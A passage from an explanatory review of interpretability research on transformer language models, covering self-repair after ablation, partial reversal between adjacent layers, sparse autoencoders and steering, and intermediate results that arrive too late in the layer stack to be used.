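| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

In the three smaller models, the right name ended with a slightly larger lead than before the damage. The 12-billion-parameter model lost about two thirds of the support that the researchers removed, partly because it had less suppression to release. Before the damage, the suppression heads cut the lead by about 25% of its final size in the 410-million-parameter model, compared with 5% in the 12-billion-parameter model.

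The researchers then held the responding heads at their usual outputs. In the 1B model, a single head supplied at least 90% of the increase in support from other attention heads, so preventing its response should have caused a drop of about one logit. The actual drop was only 0.10. When the researchers also held the suppression heads fixed, the drop grew to 0.82, slightly more than the support they had removed. The suppression heads had apparently taken over from the backup head, although they contributed nothing when it could respond. A list of the components that carried out a repair is therefore specific to one kind of damage, as a circuit is.

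In the 12B model, holding 34 responding heads fixed raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88, even though the attention heads had added only 0.07 on balance. Larger models may therefore still have backup heads whose effects other heads mostly offset, but the researchers have not yet tested this.

Some circuits may have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to represent whether something is animate, then searched the remaining components again. It found no compact replacement, though the method could miss one spread over many components.

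### What ablation can show about an undamaged model

Suppose head A adds 3 to the right answer's logit. Head B adds nothing while A is present, but adds 2.8 when A is missing. Ablating A alone lowers the logit by only 0.2, and ablating B alone doesn't change it, so a search that removes one head at a time could leave both out of the circuit. Ablating both lowers the logit by 3. If a researcher removes A first and then maps the rest, B appears to be the main source of the answer, although it added nothing in the original run. A causal map made by removing components describes the network after the removal, which can behave differently from the intact network.

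*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs mathematical cases in which patching any one of several components is enough to produce an effect, but ablating any one of them fails to show that it is necessary. Patching can therefore overstate a component's role, and ablation can understate it.

Rushing and Nanda think that most circuit searches still work despite this repair. A search only has to separate important heads from unimportant ones, repair is usually partial, and a few heads matter far more than the rest. The heads likely to be misclassified are those near the threshold.

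Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing the results. The results were close for random sets of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets where the results differed by 87% of the model's original lead, so the circuit still lacked components that matter after some removals.

Gong and colleagues propose ablating every head twice, once in the intact model and once with the known circuit heads removed, and ranking the heads by how much larger their effect is the second time. On the name task, this method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard method that scores heads in the intact model. They also used it to complete the circuits for copying repeated text in eight other models. The heads it selected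 did better than random heads in all eight models, but better than each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. The method requires the researcher to know part of the circuit already.

A more basic objection is that the later layers never received ablated states in training, so what looks like a backup may be an accident. Rushing and Nanda say they first assumed models repair themselves intentionally, but became more cautious after finding the effect of normalization. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a network outside its natural range of states. This is sometimes harmless, but it can also activate otherwise dormant pathways. If an ablation does this, we would expect to see heads that become important only after the ablation.

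Later layers can also make up for components that are damaged but not removed. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues rounded the weights of ten name-copying heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, a deliberately crude version of a common way to shrink models. The heads kept working but gave 1.70 logits less direct support to the right name, yet the name's lead fell by only 0.54 logits.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that even genuine repair isn't a reaction to damage. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They then set these neurons to graded values between their usual values on a true statement and on its false counterpart. Over this range, the contributions of later components changed roughly in a straight line:

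contribution = baseline + slope × strength of the neurons' signal

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 components, and negative for 52 of those 68. A backup that switches on only after a failure would stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation only releases opposition already present in the undamaged run.

The straight lines are good evidence that the response is gradual. Gong and colleagues also saw a gradual response in GPT-2 small, where the backups' contribution grew as they removed more name movers. But a negative slope could mean either that a component subtracts less or that it adds more. The backup name movers together already supported the right name before the ablation and supported it more afterwards, so "release of opposition" describes L10H7 better than it describes them.

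The same study shows why zero is a poor replacement value. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false version, so the neutral value is 4. Setting the neuron to 0 pushes it further toward "false" than the false statement does, instead of removing its signal. An average over many texts is closer to neutral, though it can still be far off for a particular pair of statements.

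*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that ablation results depend on the replacement value, the measure of success and the texts used for comparison, and that researchers often don't state these choices. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing normalization, changing a component's output along only one route through the network, or avoiding zero ablation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists newer remedies, such as choosing the replacement that distorts the network least, or moving an altered state back toward the states that real text produces. These methods reduce the artefacts, but the later layers still respond to a change that the researcher made. Researchers have to measure the later layers' contributions in undamaged runs to find out whether those layers also counteract earlier ones in normal operation.

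## How adjacent layers partly reverse each other

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers write to the residual stream in undamaged models. In most of the models they tested, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tends to partly reverse what the layer directly before it wrote.

For each token, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between every pair of layers' whole contributions (attention plus MLP). They averaged these similarities over about 100,000 tokens from random WikiText documents, which included several languages and some code. If layers only added new content or strengthened existing content, the similarities should be zero or positive. They mostly were for layers two or more steps apart, but between neighbouring layers the average was about −0.2, usually between −0.3 and −0.15,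 with the lowest values around −0.4.

The researchers named the effect the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism (TLCM), or adjacent-layer correction for short. The measurement shows only that the second layer opposed the first, not that the first layer made a mistake, as the word "correction" suggests.

The opposition is also partial. If two contributions are equally long and their cosine similarity is −0.2, the second removes a fifth of the first. Only 4% of the second contribution's squared length points against the first, or 16% when the similarity is −0.4. The similarity also doesn't measure how much the reversal matters for the model's predictions. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, found that cosine similarity is a poor guide to how much a model's performance drops when a layer is removed.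 Patrawala and colleagues didn't test whether blocking the reversal makes predictions worse.

### Comparison with chance

The cosine similarity of two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the width of the stream in Llama 3.1 8B, has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A similarity of −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below average, though this overstates how unusual it is, because a layer doesn't write in random directions. In the layers where correction is strongest, 500 to 800 directions account for 80% of the variation in what a layer writes.

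As a baseline, the researchers compared a layer's contribution on one token with the next layer's contribution on a different token. These mismatched pairs had an average similarity of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.1 is about three standard deviations below the average and −0.2 is about six. The baseline also rules out the possibility that one layer always adds some fixed vector and the next always subtracts it, because the mismatched pairs would then have had negative similarities too.

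Patrawala and colleagues plotted the similarities for every token and pair of neighbouring layers and found two peaks, a large one near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1. They set a cutoff between the peaks, at −0.1, and counted each similarity below it as one correction. The plot pools all layers, and the later ones show little correction, so the smaller peak may come mostly from them rather than from individual layers switching between correcting and not correcting.

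### Which models have it

Adjacent-layer correction appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. GPT-2 small contains both the copy suppression head and the backup name movers, so a model can have suppression by single heads and self-repair without adjacent-layer correction.

The researchers suggest that dropout may explain the two exceptions. Phi-3 is based on Llama 2 but adds dropout after the attention and MLP parts of each layer, as GPT-2 does. The idea is plausible because dropout can zero out part of what either of two adjacent layers writes, so the second can't reliably cancel exactly what the first wrote. But the families differ in many other ways, so testing the idea would require training the same model with and without dropout.

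Correction develops during the main phase of training. The researchers examined seven checkpoints each of three OLMo models, whose developers publish intermediate versions. In OLMo 7B, neighbouring layers did not consistently oppose each other 5% of the way through training. By 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, opposition had appeared in the middle layers, and it then grew stronger and spread to more layers. The opposition is therefore learned, and it doesn't depend on the later fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. The comparison used a single text of about 500 tokens, a PyTorch tutorial, although the researchers report that longer texts barely changed the result.

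### Which tokens have the most corrections

The researchers next had Llama 3.1 8B write essays, memos and letters in response to 100 prompts, and counted the corrections on each of the resulting 79,000 tokens. With 32 layers, a token can have at most 31. Some of the averages were:

| Token | Average corrections | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| "202" | 16.7 | 265 |
| "Jul" | 14.0 | 100 |
| "$" | 12.6 | 55 |
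| line break | 12.4 | 228 |
| "This" | 8.4 | 155 |
| "community" | 8.3 | 160 |
| "sustainability" | 7.6 | 35 |
| "blog" | 6.5 | 28 |
| marker at the start of the text | 0 | 100 |

The tokens with the most corrections are mostly numbers, dates, brackets and punctuation, while those with the fewest are mostly ordinary English words. Gemma 2 2B gave a similar ranking. Patrawala and colleagues propose that tokens have more corrections when their meaning depends more on context. The digits "202" could belong to a year, a price or a much longer number, while "sustainability" means much the same everywhere. The marker at the start of the text has no context before it.

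This explanation is an interpretation of the list, and there are exceptions. The word "this" depends heavily on context, yet it is among the 50 least corrected tokens, while "make", "high" and "access" are among the 50 most corrected. In the conference version of the paper, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) reported only that the mechanism was strongest on punctuation and numbers, which is closer to what they measured.

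Some of the top entries are also less informative than they look. "Jul", "Today" and "Knowledge" each occur 100 times, with the same number of corrections each time. They almost certainly come from the fixed header that Llama's chat format places before each prompt, so each is really one observation repeated 100 times. "Write", the first word of every prompt, is among the 50 most corrected tokens in Llama, where it follows the header, but in Gemma, where almost nothing precedes it, it has the fewest corrections of any token except the start marker.

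That contrast suggests that a token's position matters as well as its type. The researchers tested this on 2,000 long WikiText documents and found roughly one more correction per token for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. This increase fits the idea that corrections are related to processing context, but it is small compared with the gap of nearly five corrections between a line break and "sustainability".

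### Attention and MLPs

Making the same comparison separately for attention and MLPs shows that most of the opposition comes from the MLPs. Attention contributions tend to agree with each other across layers. MLP contributions oppose those of the next layer's MLP and the attention outputs just before them, including their own layer's. Attention contributions also oppose those of earlier layers' MLPs.

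Some reversal therefore happens inside a single layer, where comparing whole layers can't reveal it. The researchers think attention helps by bringing in the context that determines what to remove. They infer this from the results on tokens and context length, but did not test what happens to the correction when attention can't reach earlier tokens.

### Scaling one layer's contribution

Neighbouring layers could also oppose each other because both react to the same thing, such as the token being a digit. To test whether one layer depends on the other, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution in the input of the next. If a is the contribution, the next layer received

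stream before a + (1 + α) × a

with α between −1, which removes the contribution, and 1, which doubles it. At each setting they measured the similarity between a and what the next layer wrote.

The next layer's opposition to a grew almost linearly with a's strength, but stopped growing in proportion once a reached two to three times its normal strength. When the researchers removed a entirely, the similarity often became positive, especially in early layers, which means the next layer was writing partly in the direction of the missing contribution. They compare this to self-repair.

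This is the best evidence in the study that the next layer's output depends on the previous layer's, but it doesn't show that the next layer responds specifically to that contribution. The researchers point out that a layer receives only the sum of everything written so far, and it's unclear how it could separate out the previous layer's part. It may dampen most changes to its input, whatever their source. Repeating the test with a random vector of the same length, or with the contribution of a much earlier layer, would show how specific the response is.

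### Reversing one part and strengthening another

A single similarity value can hide very different responses. Suppose a layer writes (2, 2), and the next layer responds with −1 times the first number and 0.5 times the second, adding (−2, 1). The total is (0, 3), and the similarity is

(2 × −2 + 2 × 1) / (√8 × √5) ≈ −0.32

The second layer has entirely reversed one part of the contribution and strengthened the other by half. Suppose instead that it halves both parts and writes something new in a third direction, adding (−1, −1, 4.2) to (2, 2, 0). The similarity is again about −0.32, even though the second layer changed both parts equally.

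To distinguish these cases, Patrawala and colleagues used the Jacobian J, a table that records how a tiny change in each number of a layer's input alters each number of its contribution b. For a small change Δ,

b(x + Δ) ≈ b(x) + JΔ

They averaged J with its transpose (the same table with rows and columns exchanged), which keeps only the part that determines whether a response points with or against the change. The averaged matrix splits the stream into 4,096 perpendicular directions, each with a number λ called its eigenvalue. When the input increases by 1 in one of these directions, the layer adds λ in that direction. The layer therefore cancels the increase when λ = −1, leaves it unchanged when λ = 0, and enlarges it by half when λ = 0.5.

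In each of 50 cases of adjacent-layer correction in Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers picked the 50 directions that made up the largest part of the previous layer's contribution. The eigenvalues had two peaks, one near −1 and another near 0.5. In 50 cases without correction, they had a single peak near 0. So the next layer cancels small changes in some directions and amplifies them in others, as in the (2, 2) example, rather than simply scaling down the previous layer's contribution.

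The chosen directions account for just over 15% of a contribution's squared length, so the result doesn't show what happens to most of it. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, which supports the suspicion that these layers dampen most small changes, not just what the neighbouring layer added.

A value of λ = −1 also does not always mean that a layer has removed the signal. Averaging the Jacobian with its transpose discards any part of the response at right angles to the change. Suppose a layer rotates the stream by 90 degrees in some plane. When the previous layer writes (1, 0), this layer adds (−1, 1), and the total is (0, 1). The averaged Jacobian gives λ = −1 for every direction in that plane, as it would for a complete reversal, but the signal has only changed direction and is as strong as before.

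Layers may often move signals from one direction to another. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed full Jacobians for three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how far the directions each layer is most sensitive to overlap with those in which its effect appears. The overlap would be 1 if layers only stretched or shrank signals in place, and about 0.016 by chance. It was about 0.04 in the early layers and rose to 0.70 near the end. The early layers therefore mostly move signals to new directions.

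They also stress that about 98% of the eigenvalues of the full Jacobians are complex, which indicates rotation. This is weaker evidence, because about 99% of the eigenvalues of a random matrix of the same size would be complex too. They gave each layer a single token with no preceding text, so their results may not hold for layers that gather context.

They also found that the directions in which one layer's effect is largest overlap with those the next layer is most sensitive to only about as much as random directions would. This doesn't necessarily conflict with adjacent-layer correction, because the comparison covered only the 64 strongest directions. Directions that a layer fully reverses would tend to be among the weakest, since changes along them have little or no effect on the stream afterwards.

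### The propose-and-reject hypothesis

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features, and the next layer uses context to remove the ones that don't fit. Their example is the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202". One layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" as candidates for the size of the number. The next layer would remove "hundred" and "thousand" and leave "million".

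The hypothesis would account for the selective eigenvalues, the role of attention and the increase with context length, but the researchers say they did not explicitly test it. They did not identify any candidate features in "1,808,202" or any other text, or check whether the reversed parts were wrong and the surviving parts right. In the essays and letters they analysed, most instances of "202" were probably the start of a year such as 2024, not the end of a large number.

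The hypothesis also needs to explain why the context that rules out "thousand" so often becomes usable exactly one layer too late. In this example, the first layer's attention heads already have access to "1,808," when the model processes "202". The second layer has access to the same earlier tokens, although it also receives the results of one more layer of processing.

A simpler scheme would produce much the same pattern without any layer judging candidates. Suppose each layer uses some directions of the stream to pass a message to the next. It clears the old message m(i−1) and writes a new one, m(i), so its contribution in those directions is

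c(i) = m(i) − m(i−1)

The next layer contributes m(i+1) − m(i), so the message m(i) appears in both contributions with opposite signs. If the messages are equally long and unrelated, the contributions of neighbouring layers have a similarity of −0.5 in these directions, and those of layers further apart have a similarity of 0. If 40% of each contribution's squared length lies in such directions and the rest is unrelated, the overall similarity between neighbouring layers is −0.2.

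This scheme would also explain the positive similarity when the researchers removed a layer's contribution completely. Without layer i's contribution, the old message m(i−1) stays in the stream. The next layer then clears it, as layer i would have done, so its contribution points in a similar direction to the one removed.

Patrawala and colleagues consider whether layers might erase information to free space, but they find it puzzling that the erasure comes so soon, because only one layer can use the information first. However, a message meant only for the next layer would not need to last any longer.

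The reordering experiments of Sun and colleagues also hint that a correcting layer clears whatever it finds in certain directions, rather than specializing in rejecting its usual neighbour's candidates. Mistral 7B, from a family with adjacent-layer correction, tolerated changes in layer order better than Pythia 6.9B did. A layer that clears certain directions could still do so after a different layer, but a specialized one should work less well there. This evidence is indirect, since the benchmark scores do not show what happened to the corrections.

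The two explanations make different predictions. If layers clear messages, the reversed directions should stay roughly the same from token to token. If layers reject candidates, the reversed directions should change with the context, even when the previous layer writes the same vector. Patrawala and colleagues report how strongly layers reverse each direction, but not whether the reversed directions stay the same from token to token.

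The researchers also consider whether correction compensates for normalization, which removes information about the stream's length from each layer's input. A layer that writes too little may have no noticeable effect, so training might favour layers that write too much and let the next layer remove the excess. But the researchers note that the reversal is selective and also occurs in two designs with different normalization. Gemma 2 also rescales each contribution before adding it to the stream, and its correction is more pronounced than Gemma 1's. OLMo 2 no longer rescales a layer's input in the usual way, and its correction persists. Normalization is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, though it might affect the strength of the correction.

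Correction could also be an inefficiency of the architecture, with layers using part of their capacity to undo each other's updates. Patrawala and colleagues don't settle the question, but they suggest testing this by changing the design to reduce correction and checking whether the model predicts text better. As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication or rebuttal of the study.

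### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer writes content that the next layer removes, a tool that analyses the stream at one layer may find features the model is about to discard. The most widely used such tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits a vector from the stream into named parts:

vector ≈ constant + sum of (activation × feature direction)

The SAE is trained to reconstruct the vector accurately while keeping almost all activations at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One of the learned features responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

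Patrawala and colleagues argue that a sparse autoencoder can't distinguish lasting features from ones that the next layer will reverse. This would cause misfires, in which a feature is active on text that has little to do with its description. As evidence, they cite Templeton and colleagues, who had a language model rate active features and found that it rated over half as irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text.

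But misfires have other possible causes. Templeton and colleagues scored four features with simple descriptions in detail and found that the strongest activations all matched the description. Weaker activations of the Golden Gate feature included other bridges and monuments. This looks more like a graded response than a wrong candidate, which could be active at full strength until the next layer removes it. The stream at a middle layer also contains the contributions of many earlier layers, and for all but the latest contribution, the layer that followed could already have reversed it.

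Studies that directly test whether features last from one layer to the next get different results depending on the method. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared SAE features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens. They counted a feature as passed on if its correlation with some feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. By this strict standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in the later layers. GPT-2 has no adjacent-layer correction, so features can turn over quickly without it. Balcells and colleagues suggest that some features split or merge.

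Methods that match features across layers find more continuity when they allow the features to change more. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) found that features matched well between nearby layers, especially late ones, and *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites it as evidence that most features in the stream stay relatively unchanged across layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained a single SAE on all layers and found that, in larger models, features were more often active at several layers.

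Persistent features also tend to keep their meaning. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared the descriptions of matched features in different layers. Description similarity averaged 0.68 for pairs with very similar directions and 0.16 for pairs with little in common, and most of the persistent features represented single names such as "Matt". These results are compatible with adjacent-layer correction, which removes part of the newest contribution and can leave most of the stream unchanged. They suggest that an SAE mostly finds content that lasts longer than one layer, but none of these studies checked whether the features that vanish are the ones the next layer reverses.

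### Steering and transcoders

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to the stream, for example to make a chatbot bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers sometimes have to add up to ten times the feature's highest natural value before the behaviour changes. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the next layer cancels smaller additions, and that large ones work because they exceed what it can cancel.

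Steering may need large values partly because the next layer reverses what is added. In a direction with λ = −1, the next layer cancels an addition of 1 or 2 completely, as long as its response stays proportional. Some of the addition gets through only when the response weakens. But the researchers saw this weakening when they scaled a layer's whole contribution, not a single feature. Steering may also need large values because the rest of the text supports a different continuation. Patrawala and colleagues propose using the Jacobian to find directions that the next layer doesn't reverse, then steering along those. If correction is the obstacle, much smaller additions should be enough in those directions.

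Transcoders resemble SAEs, but they learn to reproduce the output of part of a model, usually an MLP, from its input. A transcoder can therefore include a feature that detects a candidate and subtracts it, whereas an SAE describes only the resulting vector. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can write to several later ones, so it could represent a candidate and its removal together. Patrawala and colleagues give this as one reason transcoders have produced more interpretable features than SAEs in recent comparisons. If they are right, the advantage should be smaller in GPT-2 and Phi, where neighbouring layers do not oppose each other.

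## Intermediate results that arrive too deep to be used

A layer in an ordinary transformer can use only what the layers below it have added. When an answer takes several steps, a correct intermediate result is therefore useless if it forms above the layers that could have used it. Researchers have found signs of this problem in factual questions, ambiguous words and simple arithmetic.

### A grid of tokens and layers

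The computation can be drawn as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Suppose a result first forms at layer 3 of token 2:

| Layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no access | can use it | can use it | can use it |
| 4 | no access | can use it | can use it | can use it |
| 3 | no access | result forms | no access | no access |
| 2 | no access | no access | no access | no access |
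| 1 | no access | no access | no access | no access |

Information in a transformer moves to higher layers and later tokens, never to lower layers. If layer 3 produces a result at an earlier token, layers 1 to 3 at token 4 can't use it, even if the model processes token 4 much later. A 32-layer model that reads 1,000 tokens performs 32,000 layer computations, one for each layer at each token, but no chain of dependent steps can pass through more than 32 layers.

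Later tokens also can't change the streams at earlier tokens. If a story mentions a bank and only afterwards a fishing rod, the rod can't affect the stream at "bank", because attention only reads from the current and earlier tokens. The model has to compute the right meaning in the streams at later tokens.

The exception is a result that the model writes out as text, which starts again at the bottom of the next column.

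### Questions with two steps

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 prompts of this kind and tested six Llama and Pythia models with 32 to 80 layers. They dropped prompts that a model could complete from only part of the question, for example if it also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is". They compared prompts the model completed correctly with prompts it got wrong even though it could do each step separately.

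To locate the two names, they used Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector from the stream into a separate prompt written to make the model describe it. They could read the bridge entity (here John Lennon) at the word "Imagine" in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and whether it answered correctly. On questions that the 40-layer Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average, and the final answer appeared at the last token around layer 17.

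This order suggests how a model can fail despite storing both facts. Each layer has its own weights, so if the first step finishes late, the second has to happen in layers that may not store the fact it needs, even if earlier layers do. Biran and colleagues report that the bridge entity generally appeared in a later layer for questions the model failed than for those it answered correctly. This held for four of the six models, most clearly Llama 3 8B, where the average layer was 11.9 for failed questions and 8.9 for correct ones. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the entity appeared slightly earlier for failed questions.

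They tested the explanation with back-patching, a form of activation patching in three steps:

1. Run the prompt and save the stream at one token after a later layer.
2. Run the same prompt again, and put the saved vector in place of the stream at an earlier layer of the same token.
3. Let the rest of the network run and read the answer.

The early layers thus run again on an input that already contains results from later layers. Back-patching produced the right answer for 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token.

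Those percentages count a question as rescued if any combination of source and target layer worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 combinations. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, 39% of the questions would count as rescued. Real attempts are not independent, and the successes clustered in particular layers, so luck is unlikely to explain all of them. But Biran and colleagues report no comparison with random changes to the stream. The experiment shows that many of these models can produce the right answer when an earlier layer processes a state from a later one, but it doesn't establish that the original failure happened because the intermediate result arrived too late. The researchers also say that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

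Later work casts doubt on the order of the two steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the final answer often becomes readable at the last token at or before the layer where the bridge entity becomes readable at the subject. On four-step questions, Llama 3's final answer appeared before the first bridge entity in every setting tested. If finding the answer required the bridge entity, the bridge entity should appear first.

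One possible reason is that models skip the intermediate step and rely on a direct association between the subject and the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites a study in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once such shortcuts were removed. The survey also describes a different failure, in which the upper layers boost the bridge entity so strongly that it outscores the answer. In that case the model would output "John Lennon" because the first result was too prominent, whether or not it came late. Csordás and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B did not go deeper for questions with more steps, which also fits poorly with the idea that the steps happen in strict sequence.

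Models that answer questions about images provide better evidence that timing matters. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that 11 of 14 such models were worse at recalling facts than the text-only models they were built from. These models have to recognize what is in a picture before they can retrieve a fact about it. Recognition came too late for the layers that retrieve facts in three models with a large drop in recall, but early enough in two with a small drop. This comparison doesn't depend on searching for a patch that works, but the five models may also differ in many ways besides timing.

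### The two meanings of "bank"

A similar problem can arise with a single word. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) gave Gemma 2 9B prompts in which someone with a fishing rod sees a bank, then asked whether the bank is a geographical feature. The model answered almost perfectly until they inserted unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. With three such sentences, it got half of the question pairs right. A pair counts as right only if the model also correctly answers the opposite question ("Is it a financial institution?"), so guessing would give 25%.

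Lepori and colleagues explain the errors as a race condition, a computing term for two processes that run in parallel although one needs the other to finish first. The stream at "bank" has to pick up the clue about the fishing rod before the question's tokens read from it. If they read too early, they may take in the wrong meaning, and a later correction at "bank" does not reach the answer.

Two tests indicate when an intermediate result arrives too late to be used. Blocking attention to the clue lowered accuracy only when it was done in the first half of the layers. At around layer 20, also about halfway, the logit lens began to show a difference between prompts the model would get right and those it would get wrong. The researchers repeated the analysis on a smaller Gemma model with 26 layers and found the cutoff around layer 10.

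They then used Patchscopes to follow the meaning of the ambiguous word across layers. In a prompt about a source of water, Gemma described "spring" as a software framework at layer 0, a season at layer 6 and a natural source of water at layer 8. The inserted sentences made the right meaning appear at a later layer.

However, the published examples reach the right meaning by layer 8, long before the window closes. In prompts the model got wrong, the right meaning was also less likely to have appeared at any tested layer. Some of the errors therefore seem to occur because the right meaning never appears, rather than because it appears too late.

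Back-patching the ambiguous word raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points when the researchers could choose the best layers for each question. No single pair of layers achieved this, and moving late vectors into the earliest layers often did harm. Lepori and colleagues added two controls that the two-hop study lacked:

- **Freezing.** They held the patched vector constant from the target layer up to the source layer, so the word got no extra processing. The gain was about the same, which suggests that it came from having the right meaning earlier.
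- **Noise.** They made small random changes to the stream, with 20 attempts at each layer tested. Accuracy rose only slightly.

The noise had a standard deviation of only 1% or 5% of each number in the vector, probably a much smaller change than swapping in another layer's state. Patching in a late vector from an unrelated word would be a stricter control. Even so, the frozen patch is the most direct evidence that the timing of a result can determine whether a model uses it.

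### Checking a sum before computing it

If a check happens in lower layers than the calculation, the model can't compare the two. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found this arrangement in four small models. They showed each model a worked solution to a word problem and asked whether it was valid. Some solutions contained one wrong number, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Others repeated the same wrong number, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." The model had to reject the faulty solution and accept the correct version of the same problem:

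| Model | Wrong sum, right final answer | Same wrong number in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 41% |

All four models gave the right sum every time when asked to complete the equation themselves, but they usually accepted 16 as the sum of 5 and 8 if the solution repeated it.

Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the judgement to "consistency heads", attention heads that respond when the digits of the sum match those of the final answer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, the six they tested are in layers 12 and 13. When they replaced these heads' attention patterns with stronger versions from a prompt with mismatched numbers, the model caught many more of the repeated errors. Changing six random heads did not have this effect.

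The components that compute the sum are mostly in higher layers, and a trained classifier could read the correct sum from the stream only in those layers. The consistency heads therefore compare two numbers in the text without access to the model's own calculation. The pattern is less clear in the other models. The sum was already partly readable in the middle layers of both Phi-3-Mini, which caught the most repeated errors, and Qwen-2.5-Math, which caught the fewest.

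In the last experiment, the researchers took the residual stream at layer 22 of the first digit of the stated sum and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on repeated errors in Qwen-2.5-1.5B rose by around 81%, apparently in percentage points. The gain was much smaller in Llama.

The choice of tokens suggests why the patch works. After reading "5 + 8 = 1", the model predicts the next digit, so its upper layers should contain a 3. The patch adds that 3 to the stream at the position of the wrong digit, 6. The consistency heads may detect that the sum no longer matches the "16" in the last sentence. If so, the model is still making the same simple comparison, but one of the numbers now reflects its own calculation.

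The one-way constraint explains why heads in layers 12 and 13 can't use a sum that forms near layer 22, but not why training didn't produce another comparison in the remaining layers, where the sum would be available. The study covers only single-digit addition in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, so larger models may have such a comparison.

### When every update needs another layer

Some tasks require a long series of updates, such as following a ball under a set of cups as someone swaps them. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that the one-way constraint makes transformers badly suited to this. They write the task as

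s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t))

where s(t) is the state after step t and x(t) is the new input. If the model completes one state at layer 5, it can't complete the next before layer 6. Every update pushes the state at least one layer deeper, so a 32-layer model runs out of layers after about 32 updates. In the meantime, the shallow layers at later tokens have no access to the current state.

Their examples from chatbots are less convincing than the argument itself. A user asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether Fred, a man on his way to a bank with a fishing pole, should wear boots or sandals. In its first reply, the model advised against sandals at a river bank. In its second, it told the user that Fred would very likely find an ATM there. The first reply included the words "river bank", so that meaning was available to layer 1 when the model wrote the second. In another example, Gemini 3 chose 42 as a secret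 number in its reasoning text, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that the model could read the number in that text, and they note that newer and stronger models confuse the two meanings of "bank" much less often.

The depth argument applies only if a model has to perform the updates one at a time, and often it can combine them first. To find out whether a string of eight bits contains an odd number of ones, layer 1 can combine neighbouring bits into pairs, layer 2 can combine pairs into fours, and layer 3 can combine the two fours. For a string of n bits, the number of layers grows with log₂ n, so 1,024 bits need 10 layers instead of 1,023.

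The same method works for the cups, because a model can combine two consecutive swaps into one rearrangement without knowing where the ball is. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on sequences of rearrangements and studied them with trained classifiers and activation patching. The models merged updates in groups, in some cases after working out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. The researchers found no evidence that the models followed the state step by step through the layers.

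Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer with about log n layers can reproduce n steps of any machine with a fixed number of states. For many such machines, a constant number of layers is enough. In their experiments, transformers learned such shortcuts through ordinary training for a wide variety of machines.

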